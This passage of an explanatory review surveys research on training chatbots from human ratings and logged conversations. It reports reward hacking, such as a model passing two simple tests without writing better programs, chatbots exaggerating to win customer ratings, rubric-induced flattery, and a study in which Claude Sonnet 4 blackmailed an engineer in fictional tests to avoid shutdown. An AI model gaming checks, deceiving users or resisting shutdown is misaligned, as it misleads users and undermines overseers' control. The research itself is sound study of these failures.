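A KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score for a given amount of drift, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It can therefore help a developer who knows roughly where the gold score peaks, but it does not make the reward more accurate. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

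Developers can also collect new judgments of the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If a developer splits training into k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by βd log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

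An ensemble is a group of reward models that each score the same answer. A developer can average their scores or use a low one, so that an answer does well only if several models score it highly. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to its title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles can cancel errors peculiar to one model, but if all the models learned from annotators who overlooked confident mistakes, the models will probably all fail to penalise those mistakes.

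### Rubrics for AI graders

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving an AI grader a rubric can introduce flattery, even though explicit criteria might seem to leave less room for it. They had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the social harmony rubric, graders had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

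The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values and, separately, on rubrics that emphasised the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages under the first set and 36.9% under the second. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%. The gap between the first two sets grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. For supportiveness alone, the gap reached 6.0 points.

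The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this problem, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The results therefore don't show how often rubrics cause sycophancy in commercial chatbots, but they give developers a reason to check a rubric's wording as carefully as human labels. In this small model, even rubrics that rewarded the opposite of the deliberately picked values cut inappropriate agreement by only one point from the neutral level.

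### Judging after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when the judge gives an opinion. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. A chatbot that says two of them do will probably get a better rating at the end of the conversation than one that tells the truth.

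The researchers defined the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 gave 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the customer and the judge.

When the judge compared conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In an alternative called hindsight simulation, the customer makes a decision and a language model simulates what happens next, such as finding out whether the television has 8K resolution. The judge chooses between the conversations only after this simulation. With this method, satisfaction and true utility both rose. In an online study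 with real participants, chatbots trained this way also did better on both measures.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation helps even if it is sometimes wrong. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating, which makes the judge too optimistic, but it cannot change a simulated outcome that is generated without reference to its claims. Inaccurate simulations add errors, but the chatbot cannot control those errors by exaggerating.

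Shopping suits this method because the customer soon learns whether the product meets a clear requirement. Someone who asks whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a language model's guess about the result would be much less reliable. The experiments also used chatbots with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the method works with a more persuasive chatbot.

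### Rewarding checked results

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was correct instead of on human approval. These models answered correctly more often after training, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on approval. The failure in the main experiment therefore came largely from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

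An automatic check of results is still a proxy if it is incomplete. In the main programming experiment, the model learned to pass the two simple tests without writing better programs. Even a complete set of tests covers only correctness, and can't establish whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked for it.

### Training on written principles

Before or alongside reward training, developers can also try to change what the chatbot has learned about how it should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

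Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The team had selected those examples with an AI grader. Selecting them with Anthropic's preference-trained reward model worked even worse, apparently because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

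The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. It showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving advice in line with Claude's constitution. Training on it matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The wording of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

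Training on documents, like training on conversations, can help. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their written specification before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

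This research used a commercial model, which makes it more relevant to deployed chatbots than experiments on small models. But the tests measured serious misconduct in invented situations, not whether ordinary answers were accurate or useful. A chatbot that refuses to commit blackmail might still praise a bad business plan, particularly if later training rewards such praise.

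## Training on logged conversations

A developer may have stored millions of conversations from users whose settings allow training. These logs contain prompts, answers and follow-up messages, but usually no ratings or comparisons. To train on them, the developer has to infer which answers were good, or what a better answer would have been.

Most public research uses two collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a site where people compare chatbots. Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to everyday use because LMSYS-Chat-1M has shorter conversations and more ill-defined requests.

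### Labels from what happened next

The simplest method is to judge a reply by what the user did next. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. One rule labelled a reply good if the user sent another message. Other rules required the next message to be long, or to be joyful according to an existing emotion classifier.

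For each rule, the researchers trained a model to predict the label from the conversation so far and BlenderBot's reply. They then used that model to choose the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies (best-of-n selection), so BlenderBot itself did not change. In the table, the lead is the share of human comparisons that the selected replies won against ordinary BlenderBot replies, minus the share they lost.

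| Label for a good reply | Lead, percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User wrote at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

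Selecting replies that would keep the user talking made BlenderBot more controversial, and people did not judge it to be better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into responding. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers warn that avoiding controversy could also mean avoiding serious subjects such as social injustice. The 20-word rule is harder to assess because it produced the largest lead in human comparisons but also more unfriendly replies.

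Behaviour is easier to interpret when the user has a clear task. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes disappointing star ratings from eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish and let users rate each translation from one to five stars. Half of the 69,412 rated titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12), so their ratings were not a reliable standard. But users may also have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

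The researchers also had 164,065 records of Spanish-speaking users who searched for something and clicked on a translated product title. They scored each translation by the share of its words that appeared in the user's query. For example, one user searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado", but the system translated "lock" in a product title as "cerradura". A translation with "candado" would score higher.

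Training on these scores improved the translations, while training on the star ratings did not significantly improve them. A stored query can also be used to score new translations, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation the user saw. The method suits search because the query contains words that should appear in the result. A request for career advice doesn't contain the words of a good answer, so chatbot developers need a different way to use what people write.

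### Finding feedback in users' words

Users often comment on an answer without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these comments into five types. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error and explain how to fix it, point out an error without explaining, ask for something that was missing, or express approval. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded any that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 such comments in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. Only 9 of the comments were positive.

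They then had Mixtral, an open language model, search for feedback. It found 58 of the 101 comments and flagged another 76 passages that the researcher had not counted as feedback. Some of these were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, which Mixtral classed as a request for clarification. Across the whole collection, it extracted 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative comments for every positive one. Users have more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction can get them a better answer.

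After a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 8,448 answers that had earned approval, GPT-4 rated its answers better than the base model's 78% of the time. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave 75%, so most of the improvement came simply from training on chatbot conversations. Adding negative examples with KTO, which learns from single good or bad labels, gave 79%.

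Liu and colleagues had less success with KTO. Training Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, on positive and negative feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M left its score on one benchmark unchanged and lowered its score on a harder one from 26.0 to 21.3. A good or bad label also omits what the user wanted instead, which is the most useful part of many complaints.

### Turning complaints into comparisons

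In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned complaints in WildChat into preference comparisons. GPT-4 first searched the conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. Earlier researchers had derived these signs from conversations with thumbs ratings, so the method still depends indirectly on user ratings. About 12.8% of multi-turn conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4's labels agreed with human experts' labels at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people.

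GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers. The conversation up to the unsatisfactory answer became the prompt, and that answer became the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer using the summary as instructions, along with a reminder to keep the answer safe. In other versions, smaller models wrote both answers and received the summary only for the preferred one. The dataset has 20,281 examples.

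Users never compared these answers, so Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 pairs. Without the summary of the user's preferences, GPT-4 often preferred answers that ignored what the user had asked for. With the summary as a checklist, it preferred the intended better answer more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written that answer, but only about half the time when a smaller model had, so the team filtered the smaller models' answers. Fine-tuning on the data improved models' results on standard benchmarks and on a checklist test. The checklist test is partly circular because, if GPT-4 misread a user's preference, a model can score well by satisfying the misreading.

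In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a team at Meta had the chatbot they were training revise its own answers. The team classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts at a request with some feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Llama 3.1 8B used the feedback to rewrite the earlier answer, and the team kept the rewrite only if a reward model scored it above the original. They then trained Llama on the pairs of original and rewritten answers with DPO, a method that learns directly from comparisons. During training, they also gave Llama a short profile of each user, which a model had written from that person's earlier conversations.

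The team used a second method for requests with no feedback. Llama generated 64 answers to each, a reward model scored them taking the user's profile into account, and the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

An AI grader compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. When Llama was trained the same way but wrote its new answers without seeing the users' feedback, it won 46.3% of the time. So the feedback accounted for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained, and the rest of the procedure for about 14. Without the reward model to filter the rewrites, training on them produced a gain of only 2.5 points. Ten people also compared answers from the model trained on rewrites with answers from the original Llama, and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

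To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. That makes the results harder to interpret, because the complaints in the training data were about ChatGPT's answers and some may not apply to Llama's.

Developers can also use people's reactions to train the reward model itself. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned from real conversations without human-annotated preference pairs. They matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and did especially well on tests of correctness. The researchers attribute this to users' complaints about long, wrong answers, though the benchmark results do not test that explanation. If it is correct, users catch some errors that annotators miss, perhaps because users try to apply the answers.

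### Learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. It relies on the fact that a chatbot can often correct itself once it has seen a complaint. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself:

1. Take the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
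2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given x.
3. Put o into the prompt as well, with a note saying that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. Recalculate the probabilities of the same tokens.
4. Train the model, without o in the prompt, to make tokens more likely if their probability rose in step 3 and less likely if it fell.

The size of each adjustment depends on the log-ratio

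A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

where y_i is the i-th token of the answer, y_<i is everything before it, and π is the probability that the model assigns.

Consider the user who asked for only YES or NO and objected to the answer "YES, water is wet". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave YES a probability of 0.80 and the comma after it 0.60. With the objection added to its context, it gives YES 0.88 and the comma 0.03, because it would now stop after one word. The log-ratio is +0.10 for YES and −3.0 for the comma, so training leaves YES almost unchanged, though it was correct, and strongly discourages continuing past it. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the YES.

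The note in step 3 matters because the method works only if the model treats the user's message as an instruction. A model that merely predicted which answer had led to the objection would make the wordy answer more likely, since wordy answers tend to draw this objection. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions about users and how the model reads their messages, the method implicitly maximises the reward of the user in the conversation.

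Unrelated follow-up messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the log-ratios were close to zero throughout the email.

The researchers trained four models on WildFeedback's source conversations. About 14,000 of these conversations had a follow-up message, giving 50,000 examples. They also trained one model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations that nobody had selected for feedback. The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models.

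| Benchmark | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | 8B after, random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and programming) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
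| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every benchmark when it learned from conversations rich in feedback. The smaller one improved most on open-ended requests but got worse at maths and programming, and so did the larger one when it learned from random conversations. The researchers suggest that smaller models may be less able to work out what a follow-up message implies about an answer. The other two models, from the Olmo 3 family, mostly improved slightly.

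In separate tests with simulated users, the 4-billion-parameter model adapted quickly to one person's taste. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. This speed is also a risk, because a user could steer the model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and the method has no way to separate malicious feedback from harmless feedback. The harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated ratings could therefore arise without any ratings.

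### Choosing which feedback to learn from

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If the developer treats this as a fault in the first answer, the chatbot may learn to give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who use this example in their 2026 paper, had a model decide whether pieces of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% should, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

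In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into parts and sort them into three categories. A part is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, such as a factual correction. It is a "Spec" if only some valid answers would satisfy it, such as a request for an analogy about kitchens. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", and the chatbot does not learn from it. In one set of real feedback, a Qwen3 model classed 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

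The chatbot learns its default behaviour only from the Fixes, through self-distillation. A second component learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the chatbot's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 69.7 on IFEval, compared with 67.6 when Specs also shaped the default behaviour. Removing the examples that teach the second component when to leave a draft alone had a larger effect, lowering the score to 57.6, below the original model's 65.9.

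The full system, however, raised the model's win rate against the logged answers by only about one percentage point on new requests from real users. Li and colleagues found bigger gains on a benchmark with simulated users, perhaps partly because simulated users give better feedback. An AI annotator judged feedback fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. Methods that do well with simulated users may therefore achieve much less after deployment.

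In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) try to tell whether surprising feedback is valuable or mistaken. They have a model turn each user's feedback into rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style", and also predict the rules from the request alone. If the two sets are similar across a group of related requests, they train the model directly on improved answers. Otherwise, they train a critic that suggests changes to a draft, which limits the damage from bad feedback.

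Suppose half of all feedback is noise, and sound feedback is ten times as likely as noise to match the model's prediction. Then only one in eleven pieces of matching feedback is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that sound and noisy feedback look alike when they are far from the prediction, so about half of that feedback would still be noise. The selective method did better than ordinary training on the same data, which often made models worse. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, one model's score fell from 46.5 to 32.6 with DPO but rose to 52.6 with the selective method.

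But agreement with the model is an imperfect test of quality. A user and a chatbot can make the same mistake, and the most valuable correction may be one the chatbot would never have predicted.

### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. They took prompts whose first answer had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one using the prompt, the old answer and the complaint, and the other using only the prompt. On data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

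They then fine-tuned small models on 20,000 such answers. The table shows the results for Vicuna with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
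| New answers that also used the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that such tests underrate feedback because the graders miss the improvements. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and had models revise the answers with and without simulated feedback explaining the fix. They then repeated the test with 1,000 real examples of feedback that a model had judged relevant to everyone. An AI judge that could see the feedback decided whether each revision resolved the issue.

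A second AI grader compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column below shows how often this grader chose the revision made with feedback when only that revision had resolved the issue. Ties count as failures.

| Data and model revising | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Grader chose the only successful revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
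| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The grader seems to be least accurate on errors that models can't fix without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash graded Qwen's revisions of answers with planted errors, it was right 87.7% of the time if it could also fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also changed the style more, which may have led the grader to rate them higher.

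The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. People who checked the judge's decisions about whether an issue was resolved agreed with it strongly on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but weakly on real conversations (0.24, from 63 examples). The 89%, 70% and 34% figures all depend on the judge's decisions about real conversations. The judge also checks whether a revision did what the user asked, which favours the model that had seen the request. If the user was mistaken, a revision that repeats the mistake can count as a success.

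When the errors were planted, the feedback was correct by design and explained the solution. Much real feedback is vaguer, but in a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong still raised the share of fixed answers by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. So it is reasonably clear that accurate feedback helps a model fix an answer and that AI graders can miss the fix.

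This explains why Liu and colleagues' result fell from 48% to 19% when the reward model could not see the complaint. It doesn't fully explain why the answers that used complaints failed to win even when the reward model could see the complaint. GPT-4o-mini may also have copied faults from an older model's weak answer, which it was given along with the complaint, while the competing answer was written without the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the old answer in both conditions.

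They did not train any models, so they have not shown that Liu and colleagues' training results were wrong. GPT-4 graded those results and may have missed some improvements. IFEval is a partial check, because software can verify whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. Self-distillation raised the IFEval scores of all four models, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Measuring whether users benefit would require a randomised test with a deployed chatbot.

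### Gaps in the logs

Wang and colleagues point out that many users leave without responding, and their method discards those conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 search began with a million conversations, but only about a third had more than one user message. Users may leave without replying because the answer solved their problem or because they gave up, and a method that needs a follow-up message can't use either case.

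Users also complain only about faults they notice. Suppose a chatbot makes formatting mistakes and false claims equally often, and users object to 40% of the formatting mistakes but only 2% of the false claims. The logs would contain 20 complaints about formatting for every complaint about a false claim. Training on all of these complaints could produce a chatbot that formats its answers neatly but makes nearly as many false claims as before. Extracting feedback from the logs more accurately would not solve this problem.

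Praise is rare and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In some examples they read, users praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users gave positive feedback to encourage a model to continue with a harmful task. Training on every praised answer would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks.

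Public logs are also old. The WildChat answers in the self-distillation study came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and just over half of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that Liu and colleagues used involved a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 2023. Newer chatbots may no longer make the mistakes that those users complained about, and they make others that the logs don't contain. When the self-distillation researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation avoids direct imitation, but it still learns from reactions to another model's answers, which biases its training objective. Companies with recent logs of their own chatbots have less of this problem than academic researchers.

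A few heavy users can also dominate a collection. The Meta team compared training data from 1,268 people with an equal amount from 10 people, and the data from the larger group produced a better model. Developers can reduce the influence of heavy users by limiting how many conversations they take from each person.

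## What users of deployed chatbots rate highly

Companies can also study their logs without training on them, by checking which kinds of conversation go with good ratings or heavy use. These observational studies cover people using chatbots for real problems. But they don't change the chatbot, so they can't show what causes users to approve.

### Grading conversations that nobody reads

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken a user's grasp of reality or control over their own life. They call this "disempowerment potential". They measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or what they did afterwards. They rated the potential for each of three kinds of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

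| What may be distorted | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

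Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the team used the company's tool Clio, in which language models read the conversations instead of researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests to fix code, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest. If it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. Finally, models grouped similar conversations and summarized each group for the researchers.

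Over 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated every case "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. One-level errors can also matter, because the team's analysis of approval separates moderate cases from mild ones.

The study used two sets of conversations for different purposes.

| | Random sample | Rated sample |
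|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 million | 563,612 |
| Period | 12–19 December 2025 | October 2024 to November 2025 |
| Selection | Consumer conversations | Conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, about 43,000 from each full month |
| Main use | Estimating how common the problem is | Measuring approval and changes over time |

In the random sample, Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The rated sample can't provide such estimates because users chose which conversations to rate.

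### What Claude's users approved of

Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of the sample of rated conversations. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal advice more generously than code.

Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief and showed signs of acting on it. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most still believed the theories. These users had no reason to rate Claude poorly, because they didn't know it had misled them.

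Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. In one group of conversations, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me". But Opus often identified these cases by the user's regret, so it mostly found people who were already unhappy. It would miss someone who sent the message after closing the chat and regretted it the next day. The low approval therefore doesn't show that ratings reliably detect such harm.

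Some of the higher approval may be due to timing. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated sample during the period, especially from about June 2025. Approval of all conversations also rose; the monthly figures average 77.8% before June 2025 and 82.9% from then on. If Opus had flagged 2% of conversations in the earlier period and 6% in the later one, and users had rated flagged conversations exactly like others from the same period, approval of flagged conversations would still be 81.2%, or 1.4 points above the overall average. The published comparison uses one average for all months, so it doesn't rule out this effect.

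A high rating for a flagged conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. The category for actions includes complete scripts for personal messages, which some users may have wanted and benefited from. The evidence about beliefs is more worrying, because a user who leaves with a false belief is worse informed even if the conversation was pleasant.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether subjects became more popular in months when Claude had more potential to cause harm in them. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But the data cover only about 14 months, and two trends that rise together will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The researchers add that a positive correlation could appear even if users disliked potentially harmful conversations in every subject, if they disliked them less in some subjects than in others.

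### Would a reward model favour the same answers?

Thumbs ratings can affect training only if developers use them, so the team also tested a standard preference model (or reward model). It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that each ended with an opening for a harmful answer, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The team had Haiku answer each one ten times under instructions to be as validating and decisive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that produced harmful answers most often. Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of those 32 times without the instructions, and Opus judged whether each answer supported the distortion.

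The team used best-of-n selection with the standard preference model, choosing from larger and larger groups of answers. For comparison, they also used two artificial scoring rules, one that chose a harmful answer whenever the group contained one and one that always avoided harmful answers. Selecting with the preference model did not substantially change the share of harmful answers, so it did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such conversations. However, if a chatbot already gives harmful answers, training it against a similar reward model would probably leave them about as common as before.

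The result depends on what Opus classified as harmful. In one example, a parent asks whether to give a screaming three-year-old ten more minutes of television. Both answers advise sticking to the limit. One gives firm instructions and scores 1.25, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best and scores 0.56. Opus classified only the first as supporting distortion. In another, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks Claude to "just decide for me". The answer that decides scores 0.84, and one that gives similar advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable scores −0.14.

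If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the leads correspond to expected win rates of about 67% and 73%. Many people would agree with the preference model here, since a direct answer may be kinder to someone who has said they can't think straight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Opus sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed the same, or to identical advice because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best". Such random errors would also make it harder to detect a real preference in either direction.

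### ChatGPT users' next messages

OpenAI has used follow-up messages to measure user satisfaction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A language model classified each interaction as good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, if there was one. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by mid-2025.

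The balance varied by subject. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one when users were expressing themselves, a category that includes personal reflection and role play. The ratio was 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia, such as making images. This may be partly because users can easily tell when a program crashes or a picture has the wrong number of people, while poor personal advice may seem fine during the conversation. Casual chat also gives people more chances to be friendly.

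These ratios depend heavily on how the classifier defines satisfaction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, found far more complaints than praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They studied different users and chatbots, but they also used a different method, which looked for explicit feedback. OpenAI's classifier may count a wider range of friendly replies as good. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI published the prompts for the study's other classifiers but not for this one.

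Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier's labels with users' thumbs ratings. Requests for information or advice scored higher on both measures than requests for ChatGPT to produce something. This agreement is some evidence that the classifier detects satisfaction. But the same user supplies both signals at about the same time, so a user convinced by a false answer could give it a thumbs-up and also thank ChatGPT.

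People also find satisfaction hard to identify from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, reports that the validation used 149 conversations from WildChat. Human judges agreed on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the subject of the conversation. Random errors largely average out over a million messages, but errors that occur more often in some subjects do not.

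### Longer conversations and satisfaction

Developers can measure a conversation's length without interpreting its words, but length is not consistently related to satisfaction. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) examined ratings of Chirpy Cardinal, a voice chatbot built by a Stanford team for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Amazon connected users to a randomly chosen competitor and invited them to rate it out of 5 afterwards. Half of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations lasted less than 2 minutes 16 seconds, and a tenth lasted more than 12 minutes.

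Average ratings rose with the number of turns, then fell in the longest conversations. The team suggests that the chatbot ran out of new material and users grew dissatisfied. An earlier analysis of all the competition's chatbots had found that longer conversations generally received higher ratings. Both findings can be true if people talk longer to better chatbots but an unusually long conversation exhausts what any one chatbot can do.

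Ratings also vary with the stage of the conversation. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Conversations in which users progressed through a task tended to have higher ratings, while those with extra turns spent on greetings or searching tended to have lower ones. These correlations were weak (−0.16 for greetings and −0.08 for searching), and no single feature of a conversation predicted ratings well.

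*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied return visits instead of ratings, using the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who had used Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions came back fewer times than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Keeping users in longer conversations may therefore not make them return more often.

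Part of this pattern could be statistical. Someone whose only session with Zo lasts 100 exchanges has an average of 100, while someone who has the same long session plus nine sessions of 10 exchanges each has an average of 19. Extreme averages are more likely among people with few sessions, even if long sessions don't discourage people from returning. This wouldn't explain why the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions than average, but they may have spread a similar amount of conversation over more visits.

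The relationship also looks different depending on users' main reason for talking to Zo, which teams of human judges assigned after reading the logs. The table leaves out people who tried Zo only briefly.

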